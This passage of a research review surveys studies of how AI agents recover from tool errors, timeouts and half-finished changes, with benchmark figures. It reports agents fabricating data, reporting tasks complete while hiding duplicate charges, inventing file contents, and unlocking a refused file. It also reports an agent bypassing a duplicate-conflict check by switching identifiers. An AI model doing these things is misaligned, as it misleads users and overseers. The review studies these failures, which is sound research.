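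The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain may come from adding a stronger model, so it doesn't show what the agents could have done alone. The monitor helped least when data was incomplete, which is where agents most needed help. Fabrication in those runs fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor activates only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of those 324 runs. The code checks can also miss incomplete data, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

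An instruction never to make up data had a similar weakness. It lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not when the data were incomplete, since an agent that believes it has all the rows doesn't think it is making anything up.

### Whether reasoning helps

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps an agent catch a failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared three reasoning models, which think at length before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, while DeepSeek's 4-point gap could be due to chance.

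Kaynar and colleagues removed the same agents' written reasoning, so that the agents went straight to the next action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the data were incomplete. Correct answers stayed at about 45%.

Both studies found that reasoning made no difference to how often agents succeeded. They differ on whether it helps an agent notice that something is wrong, but they compared different amounts of reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. The other study compared a lot with a little, because its ordinary models could still comment on a result before their next call. Perhaps a little reasoning helps an agent notice problems and more adds nothing.

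The studies also measured different things. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an agent counted as noticing a fault only if it wrote about the fault. A reasoning model that spotted a wrong value and worked around it without saying so could be counted as missing it, which would fit the finding that reasoning models changed course more often. Final answers are better evidence because they don't depend on how much an agent comments.

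The apparent conflict may be small. Reasoning seems to make agents more likely to admit failure instead of stating a wrong answer, but not more likely to find the right one. Researchers could check this by grading the final answers of the reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on the same faults.

### Finding another route

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested whether agents that notice a failure can find another way to reach their goal. They used 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them, which agents found by typing a description into a search tool. Every question had at least two separate solutions. When an agent called its first function, the system switched that function off and replied that it "is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

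With all functions working, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 60.5%. With the first function switched off, their scores fell to 41.1% and 38.4%. These models are old now, but the reasons they failed are still instructive. In more than half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When another model, Qwen 2.5, was given only the three functions it needed, the fault hardly affected its score. The main difficulty was finding a replacement among thousands of functions, and an agent could search for one in advance.

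In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced a more detailed test called ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task has an underlying graph whose nodes are tool calls, with arrows showing which calls need the output of others. For example, one tool looks up a share price in dollars, a second converts it to euros and a third emails the result.

The graphs come in four types, with 100 tasks of each:

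- One has a single route with no alternatives.
- Another has a step with a simple substitute, such as a second weather service.
- A third requires the agent to replace a whole series of calls with a different series.
- The most complex graphs combine several of these choices and have six valid routes on average.

Faults either come with an error message or return bad data without one, and they either disappear on a retry or are permanent. Each of the four combinations has its own right response. The agent should retry after a temporary fault. After a permanent one, it should take another route, or stop and report the problem if there isn't one. The fault affects whichever of the alternative tools the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

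The table shows how often four of the nine models completed their tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for a standard prompt and the second is for a prompt that warned the agent about failures.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary bad data | Permanent bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
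| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0 → 71.3% | 34.8 → 46.8% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.8 → 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0 → 66.3% | 32.5 → 37.0% | 8.0 → 14.8% | 8.5 → 17.0% |

With the standard prompt, a permanent error cut success by half or more, although the agent could read the error message. Bad data cut success to 12% or less, although Zhu and colleagues designed the data to be obviously wrong. For example, a tool might report minus five items in stock, or give the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. Agents noticed more than half of the wrong values in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, but there they only had to remark on the problem, not respond correctly and then finish the task. The prompt in that study also told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which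 hinted that this might happen.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate, defined as

recovery rate = (runs in which the agent met the fault and responded correctly) / (runs in which the agent met the fault)

Recovery is measured separately from the rest of the task, since an agent may recover well from a fault and then make an unrelated mistake. With the warning, the average recovery rate was 81% for temporary errors, which an agent can get past by retrying, but only 38% for permanent ones, which require finding another way.

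Across six models with downloadable weights, each tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success on tasks without faults, but only 4.88 points in the recovery rate. The paper's headline result is the ratio of these gains: recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with scale than ordinary success.

This ratio is fragile. Three of the six models are from the Qwen family, with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, and all three completed about 42% of the tasks when there were no faults. The upward trend in ordinary success with size must therefore come from comparing Qwen with other companies' models, which differ in training as well as size. Wang and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for the same conclusion, because they compared models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families. The larger models generally answered more questions, but were no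 more resilient when a function failed.

### An ability that agents don't always use

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results suggest that some of these failures have little to do with ability. With the warning, its success on tasks with temporary errors rose from 49.0% to 75.5%, almost the same as its 76% to 77% on tasks without faults. The warning said that tools might fail, that other tools might do the same job, and that the agent should consider whether the data made sense. It never directly told the agent to retry a failed call, although an example of a final message mentioned a retry. Claude could evidently already retry a call, but often didn't without a reminder. DeepSeek hardly needed one, since it completed 68.0% of tasks with temporary errors under the standard prompt and 69.8% of tasks without faults.

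Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor prompting solves the problem. Claude's result on temporary errors contradicts this. Their prompt did fall short on the other three kinds of fault, where Claude still completed only 25% to 40% of the tasks. But they tested only one warning, so a better one might do more. Some improvements were also large, with Gemini's success on temporary bad data rising from 6.8% to 43.3%.

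However, some of the gains don't reflect better rerouting. The warning also told agents to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a required step. On the 100 tasks with only one route, stopping and reporting counts as success after a permanent fault. The standard prompt didn't mention stopping and told agents to complete every part of the task, so an agent that carried on was arguably following its instructions.

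When errors were permanent, the warning raised Gemini's success on tasks with a single route from 9% to 60%, but its success on tasks with another route stayed at about 37%. Gemini got better at knowing when to stop, but not at finding another route. DeepSeek improved from 5% to 39% on the single-route tasks, but only from 45% to 49% on the others. Claude was the exception, improving from 34% to 46% on tasks where another route existed.

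Because the warning comes before the first action, an agent could use it to plan a fallback or simply to respond better when a tool fails. The scores are the same either way, so they can't show whether the warning led to any planning.

A smaller change can have a similar effect. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, varied where the error message appeared in the conversation. An agent normally receives it as the result of its tool call. After a temporary error in this position, five of six small and medium-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and instead noted in the user's message which call had failed and with what error, the same five models responded correctly almost every time. Adding advice on what to do also helped, but most models improved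 without it.

This is further evidence that a model can have the ability to recover and not use it. The behaviour is also fragile. After the same change, Llama-3.1-8B no longer stopped when an error was impossible to fix, and it stopped in none of 60 cases even when the note said "Do not call any tool again". When the researchers put the note in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the failed call left in place and a new message after it.

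Woo and colleagues built this last version into the software that runs the model and tried it on the two fault-injection tests described above. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, success rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, it made no measurable difference. The software had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. A program that was given the type of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher.

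Advice to retry is also risky outside a test, because the first attempt may have gone through despite the error.

### Giving up too soon or too late

After an error, an agent also has to decide whether to keep trying. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that stop too soon. They gave the agents 47 tasks in seven simulated apps, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading app, with more than 300 tools and occasional random failures. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the tasks, while three human volunteers with the same tools and documentation completed 93.6%.

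Li and colleagues read through the runs and found agents that met a temporary error, politely explained why the task was impossible and gave up. They call this "strategic defeatism" and saw it most in GPT-5. Consistent with this, GPT-5.1 averaged 2.6 successful tool calls per task, compared with about 10 for both Gemini 3 Flash and the humans, and completed only 19% of the tasks. But a low number of calls doesn't show why the agent stopped, and the gap between models and humans includes many mistakes unrelated to tool errors.

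In the same study, agents often assumed that an app was empty when they started, which is closer to a failure of planning. In one example, the shopping cart already contained a banana. The agent added the item the user wanted and checked out, buying both. No tool failed, so the agent saw no error to react to and could have avoided the mistake only by looking in the cart first.

Other agents don't stop soon enough. Wang and colleagues gave agents questions but only useless functions to answer them with. Llama 3.3 often gave up before reaching its limit on attempts, but Qwen 2.5 usually kept going. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access and save the results in a file. With the ordinary error message, the agent running on Qwen3-32B wrote a file in three of six runs. Since it never had the data, it must have invented the contents.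 When a new user message repeated the error and advised telling the user, the agent reported the problem in all six runs, and so did one running on a smaller Qwen model.

Researchers don't always count stopping as success, though. In one part of their study, Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file that the system had refused to open. DeepSeek's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The researchers count this as recovery, and it was harmless in their test. But in a real company, somebody may have locked the file on purpose, in which case the agent should not unlock it.

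## What do agents do when they cannot tell whether an action went through?

What an agent does before a timeout partly determines whether it can find out afterward what happened and whether it can retry safely.

### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent sends a request to charge a customer $40 for a subscription, and the request times out after 30 seconds. The request may have been lost before it reached the payment service, so the customer hasn't been charged. The service may have charged the card but its reply was lost, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the service will charge the card later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't know whether to send the request again.

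Engineers knew about this problem long before language models existed, and their two main remedies are the read-back and the idempotency key. If the acknowledgement of a charge is lost, the agent can read back the customer's list of charges to see whether it went through. This works only if the list is up to date. If the list is two minutes behind, it won't show a charge made one minute ago, and an agent that trusts it will charge the customer again. With an idempotency key, the agent can repeat the request using the same key, and the service returns the result of the first charge.

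Of the two remedies, only the key requires foresight. An agent can decide to do a read-back after the timeout, but it has to include the key in the first request, before anything has gone wrong. A key is therefore a contingency plan that is visible in the log.

### A test with a hidden ledger

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a test called LIMBO to measure what agents do when they cannot tell whether an action went through. It simulates six services a company might use: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks are routine, such as announcing a new release on two platforms, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. Agents can wait, ask a human operator for help, and list any operations they are unsure about in their final report.

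In most episodes, Li made one write go wrong in one of twelve ways:

- Four are timeouts. The request never runs, or it runs and the reply gets lost, or it runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or it runs after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.
- Two are general server errors, one after a write that failed and one after a write that worked.
- One is a timeout on a batch of database rows of which only the first half went in.
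- One is redelivery, in which the network delivers a request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success message.
- Four are errors with a clear meaning, such as a lasting outage or a renamed field.

A hidden ledger recorded everything the services did, and the grader compared it with what the task required. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. Tests such as ToolMaze score whether the agent completed the task, so a duplicate usually doesn't lower its score.

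Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. The table shows how often agents in a simple harness carried out a write more than once. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
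| It ran 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| It ran twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled the lost acknowledgement almost perfectly because they checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. They still retried when necessary. When the request had never run, agents finished the task in 99% of episodes and created a duplicate in 0.6%.

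The weaker models often did not check whether an action had gone through, especially after a server error. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini got an error when it sent an email, although the email had gone out. It immediately sent the email again and reported that the task was complete.

The 74% for redelivery reflects the services more than the agents. An agent that sees a success message has no reason to check, and a check would come too late to prevent the duplicate. Only a key in the original request can do that, and only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. All eight models in the table therefore scored 74% or 75%.

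Li also estimated that, for faults that an immediate read-back can resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation that the analysis could explain. For late and repeated requests, the model accounted for only 8%, while the service's rules, such as whether it accepted a key, accounted for 81%. The harness made almost no difference. Three ready-made agent programs, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, produced about as many duplicates as the simple harness did with the same models.

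### Why checking isn't enough

A late request can catch out a careful agent. Here is how it might happen with the $40 charge, if the payment service doesn't accept keys:

- At 0 seconds, the agent sends the charge.
- At 30 seconds, it gets a timeout.
- At 35 seconds, it lists the customer's charges and finds none.
- At 40 seconds, it sends the charge again, and the service confirms it.
- At 45 seconds, it lists the charges again, finds exactly one and reports success.
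- At 90 seconds, the service processes the first request, and the customer has now paid $80.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same in LIMBO when it had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. After a timeout, it looked for the post, didn't find it, posted again and checked the result. It then opened the ticket, sent the email and reported that it had finished. The original post appeared at 90 seconds.

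Some agents waited before trying again, but not long enough. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a request that went through late created a duplicate. Almost all of them were using services that are slow to show new records, and they waited the documented delay, counted from the timeout. Suppose sent emails take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and checks at 150 seconds sees only the emails sent in the first 30 seconds. If the original email goes out at 90 seconds, it won't appear until 210 seconds.

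Li proves that no better method of checking can solve this problem. The proof compares two cases in which a write without a key times out. In the first, the request was lost and will never run. In the second, it will run δ seconds after the timeout. An agent that always completes the task within T seconds of the timeout in the first case must resend the request within that time, because resending is the only way to complete it.

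If the same agent is in the second world, and δ is longer than T plus the time a new record takes to appear, every check it makes in the first T seconds gives the same answer as in the first world. It therefore sends the request again, as it did in the first world. When the original request also runs, there are two charges.

There are two ways around the proof's result. First, the service can guarantee that any request still in progress will finish within some time Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ plus the visibility delay, after which a read-back is reliable. In the email example, Δ would be 60 seconds, measured from the timeout, and the visibility delay would be 120 seconds, so the agent would have to wait until the 210-second mark.

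Agents can also ask someone or report that the outcome is unknown, instead of trying to complete the task. GPT-6 Astra did this more than most models and duplicated only 25% of late requests, compared with 46% to 72% for the other frontier models. On the same LinkedIn task, it asked the operator and posted once. LIMBO's setup favors this option, because its operator knows what happened to every failed write and replies within 15 simulated minutes.

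Agents sometimes did better when they had no way to check whether an action went through. When a write went wrong on a social platform in LIMBO that has no list of posts, the frontier models asked the operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated the post in 13%. On services with a reliable, up-to-date list, they duplicated 28% of the writes that were unsafe to repeat, because they trusted the list and it couldn't show a request that hadn't run yet.

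### Why one key is enough

Li's second proof shows that a key removes the problem. Suppose a service acts on each key at most once, answers any repeat with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then send the same request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Every copy of the request carries that key, including copies that arrive late or are duplicated by the network, so at most one takes effect. The agent stops only when the service confirms the action, so at least one takes effect, and the action happens exactly once.

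In the timeline, the retry at 40 seconds would charge the customer, and the service would reach the original request at 90 seconds and ignore it. The agent wouldn't need to check the list of charges.

Retrying with the same key only works if the service still stores that key. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the lifetime of a key, the longest possible delay of a request and the time a record takes to appear as three separate guarantees. A service may offer one of them and not the others. If it deletes keys after a day, a later retry with the same key may create a second charge.

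The service also has to support keys. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks in which a write succeeded but its reply was lost. With a harness that only retried, 53% of trials produced a duplicate. When the harness added a key to every write, this fell only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services used the key. Those three had no duplicates. On five of the services that ignored keys and had no other protection, all 400 trials produced a duplicate.

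### How long an agent would have to wait

Few services promise a maximum delay, so an agent without a key would have to guess how long the delay could be. Li tested how well guessing works with a harness that held back any repeated write, waited a set time after the original request, plus the documented visibility delay, and then checked whether the original had taken effect. The table shows how often four models completed the task with no duplicates and how many simulated minutes an episode took on average. The experiment did not cover every combination.

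| Policy | 90-second delay | Minutes | Random delay, 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforced wait | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Every write accepts a key | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

When the delay is always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes works better than offering keys, since agents don't always use keys correctly. When the delay can be as long as two hours, even an hour's wait fails in about one episode in six. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, and real services may usually be quicker. But an agent that doesn't know the range can't tell how long to wait.

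### Keys as evidence of foresight

In some LIMBO episodes, a write succeeded but the agent got an error. When the tool accepted a key, the frontier models attached one in 98% of these episodes, though nobody had told them to, and the weaker models attached one in 85%.

In a separate experiment, Li made the services accept a key for every write that was unsafe to repeat, and described the new option in the tools' documentation. Across four models, the share of faulty episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, and from 61% to 9% for requests that ran late.

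The most informative result is for redelivery, where duplicates fell from 74% to 7%. Agents get no error in these episodes, so any key that prevented a duplicate must have been in the original request. By this measure, agents protected themselves in advance in about nine out of ten cases where they needed to.

This is the best evidence so far that agents prepare for failure, but it has limits. The tools had a labelled field for the key and a description of what it did. Filling in that field takes much less imagination than deciding, without a hint, to export a table before deleting it. The models were probably also trained on a lot of code that adds keys to payments, so they may add them out of habit. That habit still protects the customer, but it may not extend to risks that have no standard field.

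The request for every action to happen exactly once may also have encouraged the agents to use keys. Li tested the agents without that request, but compared duplicates, not the use of keys.

LIMBO also suggests that agents weren't weighing the consequences of a mistake. After an ambiguous failure, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but agents that considered the damage should have repeated the irreversible writes less often.

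Agents also made mistakes with keys. In the experiments with late requests and keys on every write, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key, 68% caused one. The only other duplicates came from two retries in which the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. An agent that does this seems to know that keys matter for retries, but not that a retry must reuse the original key.

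Human programmers also write retries that can repeat an action that already went through. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a storage system called Bodega whose client program gives each retry a new identifier, so the server treats it as a new request. Suppose one user sets a value to 1 but the confirmation is slow to arrive. A second user sees the 1 and changes it to 2. The first user's program then times out and retries, which changes the value back to 1.

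### What agents reported afterwards

Agents seldom told the user about the duplicates they caused. In the main LIMBO experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, although the final report had a place to do so.

Redelivery probably accounts for close to half of these episodes. In those, the agent received only a success message, so it could not have reported a problem. After a timeout, however, the agent had a record of sending the same request twice, and it could have mentioned this even if its last check found only one charge. A user who read "first attempt timed out, second succeeded" would know to check the account again later.

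Planning for this kind of failure would include checking again later or warning the user. Most agents seem to have treated the action as done once a read-back looked right.

### Without the words "exactly once"

Telling an agent to do everything exactly once alerts it to the danger of duplicates, and real users rarely say this. Li reran the same episodes with six models without that instruction. For faults that a read-back can resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. For late requests, duplicates rose from 58% to 71% across all six models.

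The strongest models therefore mostly check without a reminder, at least when checking is enough. The others largely depend on one. Similarly, in ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 retried temporary errors far more reliably when warned that tools might fail.

When Li deleted the documentation's statements about how up to date each list was, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of episodes. Adding an explicit warning that a write was unsafe to repeat made little difference.

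A message meant to help agents can also lead to more duplicates. One version of the harness told agents that it would check before letting through any identical retry. When requests were late, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The check couldn't detect a late request either, but the model seems to have relied on it.

### Retrying without a check

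Other studies have found much more careless behaviour than LIMBO did, partly because they gave agents less to work with. *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) introduced the approach of showing an agent the same timeout whether or not the action had taken effect. It used 81 software engineering scenarios. According to Li, Sun's five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable key or a way to query the action's status.

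The contrast with the 0.5% in LIMBO is smaller than it looks. An agent without a status query has nothing to check, so it can only retry or leave the job unfinished. LIMBO's agents nearly always had a read-back, and when they didn't, they could ask the operator. Sun left out delayed visibility, so the study doesn't show whether agents would have trusted an out-of-date answer.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested a program that sits between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous response, the program checks whether the action took effect and retries only if it didn't. In one task, agents had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. In the other, they had to record an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the program cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

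These figures are weak evidence of how agents behave on their own, because the agents in the comparison group were prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The experiment also tested only one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault rate.

A further comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. Agents succeeded in about 80% of runs when the harness checked but never retried, and in about 72% when it also retried where necessary. With so few runs, the difference may be chance, but retrying didn't raise the success rate here.

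The keys in this study may not prevent every repeated action, because the program builds each one partly from the current time, rounded to an interval. The program reuses the key for its own retries, but if the model repeats the call in a later interval, the service could receive a different key and carry out the action again.

### Judging the decision and not the luck

An agent that retries blindly will sometimes be right because the first request was lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tries to keep that luck from affecting the score. It shows a model a timeout and a follow-up check that found nothing, asks for one decision, and works out what that decision would lead to in every situation that fits the evidence. The table gives the number of times the action would happen, where the correct number is one.

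| Decision | The request never ran | It is still in progress | It ran but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait or leave the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Their rule allows a retry only if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. A read-back that finds nothing doesn't meet that standard.

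In their main experiment, the researchers explained all this in the prompt and gave the original key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra retried with the right key every time. So did GPT-5.6 Luna, until the researchers added a line with a second, useless key. When they called it an "Alternative key string", Luna still used the right key in 39 of 40 cases. When they called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 cases, used the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. The pattern held with other wordings, with 113 of 120 decisions correct for neutral descriptions and 27 of 120 for descriptions that mentioned recovery.

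Luna evidently had the information it needed. The prompt included the rule that different keys don't protect each other's requests, and the right key was available in every case. But the models had their hidden reasoning switched off and could write only a short answer, so Luna might do better if it could reason first. The four tasks were also very similar.

In a second experiment, the models had no key and were told at most that the evidence was weak. Terra chose to retry in 358 of 384 cases, and an older model, GPT-5.4, in 290 of 384. Both chose "retry" less often when it was the first option listed, by 17 to 27 percentage points. None of these retries was justified under the researchers' rule, but the researchers don't count them as errors because the models were never told that a lookup might be out of date or that the first request might still run. The order of the options has nothing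 to do with the risk, so its effect is harder to excuse.

These experiments begin after the timeout, and the first one supplies the key, so they test how well a model reacts. Even for that purpose, a single decision may not reliably predict what an agent will do over a whole task. In one of the researchers' supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 cases. In LIMBO, where a model with the same name could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65% of late requests. The settings differed in other ways, but a model that declines to retry when asked once may still retry a few steps later.

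### Leaving the job undone

The main danger discussed so far is doing something twice. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, found that many agents make the opposite mistake of leaving the action undone. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 12 tasks that required a change such as a booking, refund or purchase order. The first attempt at the key step returned a status such as "pending", with a message that the result wasn't yet confirmed. In half of the episodes the step had taken effect, and in the other half it hadn't and never would. The agents could always check whether it had.

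In 310 episodes, agents received a reply that did not tell them whether a step had taken effect. They checked the affected item first in 63 episodes, repeated the step first in 12, and did neither successfully in the other 235. Most of those 235 episodes ended with the agent submitting its work as finished. The step had taken effect in 119 of the 235, and agents completed the task in 52 of those. They completed none of the 116 tasks where it had not taken effect.

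Three of these models couldn't complete a single task even when nothing went wrong. But the two strongest had the same trouble. Each completed 11 of the 12 tasks under normal conditions, and they completed only 11 and 12 out of 24 when the reply was unclear. An agent that never checked would get about half right, because doing nothing is the correct response in half of the episodes.

In LIMBO, by contrast, agents almost always finished the job when a timed-out request had never run. This may be partly because the models were stronger, but the wording may also matter, since a timeout looks like an error and "pending" sounds like progress. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents similarly noticed most failures that came with an error message and missed many that didn't. An agent that expected its actions to fail sometimes would have reason to confirm a pending refund before telling the customer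 about it.

Agents may also use the evidence they have poorly. In a study of recovery, Zhu, Chen and colleagues gave two models the same facts about each unfinished task, and a safety program blocked any action that could cause a duplicate. In 58 cases, the models reached a safe and provable finish 9 times on their own and 30 times when a planning program also suggested the next step.

The researchers gave the planner an unusual advantage, a list of every possible outcome and delay. It may not have needed to look far ahead, because in a separate test without language models, three simpler programs completed as many tasks as the planner did, 28 out of 37. At least 21 of the 58 cases had a safe way to finish that the models missed on their own, even though the safety program had already ruled out the dangerous moves.

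## What happens when a change stops halfway?

An agent may have no way to learn what happened after a timeout, but when a block of code crashes partway through, it usually can, because the error message names the line that failed and the lines before it have already run. Its problem then is continuing from a state that nobody intended.

### A crash on the third call

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a $30 lamp and have it sent to a new address. The agent writes a short program that adds the lamp to the cart, creates the address and places the order. The first two calls work, but the third crashes because the program misspells the name of a field.

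A careful agent looks at the cart and the list of addresses, finds the lamp and the new address, corrects the spelling and runs only the last line. A careless agent corrects the spelling and runs the whole program again. The cart then holds two lamps, the account has two copies of the address, and the order costs $60. Another agent might empty the cart before starting over. That avoids the second lamp but also removes anything the user had been keeping in the cart, such as a birthday present.

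The agent could have lowered these risks by checking what was already in the cart and the payment details before running anything, and by placing the order in a separate step. If all the changes were in one database, it could have used a transaction, which keeps either all of the changes or none.

### How often the second attempt does damage

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for crashes like this in recorded runs of AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing Python code. The faults arose in the agents' own programs and were not injected. In 13,988 runs, the researchers found 1,897 blocks of code that crashed after at least one write. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the writes again.

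Repeating a write can be harmless, since setting a delivery date twice leaves the same date. To measure actual harm, the researchers sampled 100 crashes from models released before 2025 and 100 from later models. They replayed each run and saved the databases at three points:

- Snapshot A shows the databases just before the block that crashed.
- Snapshot B shows them just after the crash.
- Snapshot C shows them at the end of the run.

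If A and B differ, the block changed something before it crashed. The changes between B and C show what the agent did next. Two language models judged whether the task allowed those changes, and one of the researchers reviewed every case the models labelled harmful.

The snapshots confirmed a partial execution in 145 of the 200 cases, and the researchers could determine the outcome in 143. The agent did harm in 30 of them, in one of three ways. Duplication means applying an effect twice, as with the second lamp. Destruction means deleting something that was already there and unrelated to the task. A wrong change is a new write that the task didn't call for, such as ordering the wrong product.

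| Model | Confirmed cases | Duplication | Destruction | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B | 56 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Others | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three times gpt-oss-20b destroyed data, it emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. One of its wrong changes left an address record with the text of a message where the street should be. The agents repaired none of the 30 harmful changes before they finished.

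The raw rate of harm is 21%. The estimated rate for the whole collection is higher, at 24.6%, with a margin of error from 15.6% to 34.4%, because older models produced almost three quarters of all the crashes and did harm more often. The rate was 29.5% for models released before 2025 and 14.6% for later ones.

Even the lower figure is weak evidence about today's best models. A single setup running gpt-oss-20b, a small model with downloadable weights, accounts for 77 of the 82 cases in the newer group, and only nine of the 200 sampled crashes came from models released in 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases involve the shopping app, because the snapshots only partly covered the file, mail and payment apps.

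The crash may not have caused the harm either. An agent can order the wrong product without a crash, and the researchers had no comparable crash-free runs. The crash is a more plausible cause of the 20 duplications, because a second attempt is an obvious way to produce a second copy.

### Why counting repeated calls misses most of the harm

Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple monitor for repeated writes. It raises an alarm when the agent's first block after a crash calls the same function as a write that had already succeeded, unless that function is safe to repeat. They tried it on all the sampled crashes with a known outcome, including those where the snapshots hadn't confirmed a partial execution.

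The monitor's alarms were correct 91% of the time. It caught 21 of 28 duplications but no other kind of harm, so it caught 41% of the 51 harmful cases overall, and 15% in the newer group. The monitor only detects repeated actions, so it misses mistakes like emptying a cart or ordering the wrong lamp for the first time. Catching those requires comparing the state of the apps with what the user asked for.

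### New identifiers for old operations

An idempotency key should stop the duplications if the agent reuses it. In a small pilot, the researchers replayed 17 of the runs up to the crash and let gpt-oss-20b continue. They gave the model a function that carries out each write under a key the model chooses.

The function made no measurable difference to how often the agent did harm. The agent did harm in 6 of 17 runs without the function and in 5 with it. When the researchers also blocked every write that went around the function, the agent did harm in 7. The model generally treated each rewritten call as a new operation and gave it a new identifier. In one version of the test, the researchers attached identifiers to the original calls. The function then reported a conflict on three repeats of finished work, and each time the model got past the conflict by choosing a new identifier.

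In LIMBO, agents that retried a request with a key nearly always reused that key. They ran on stronger models than the pilot's agent, and they were repeating one request, while the pilot's agent was rewriting a whole program. Either difference could explain why the results differ, but the pilot is too small to tell.

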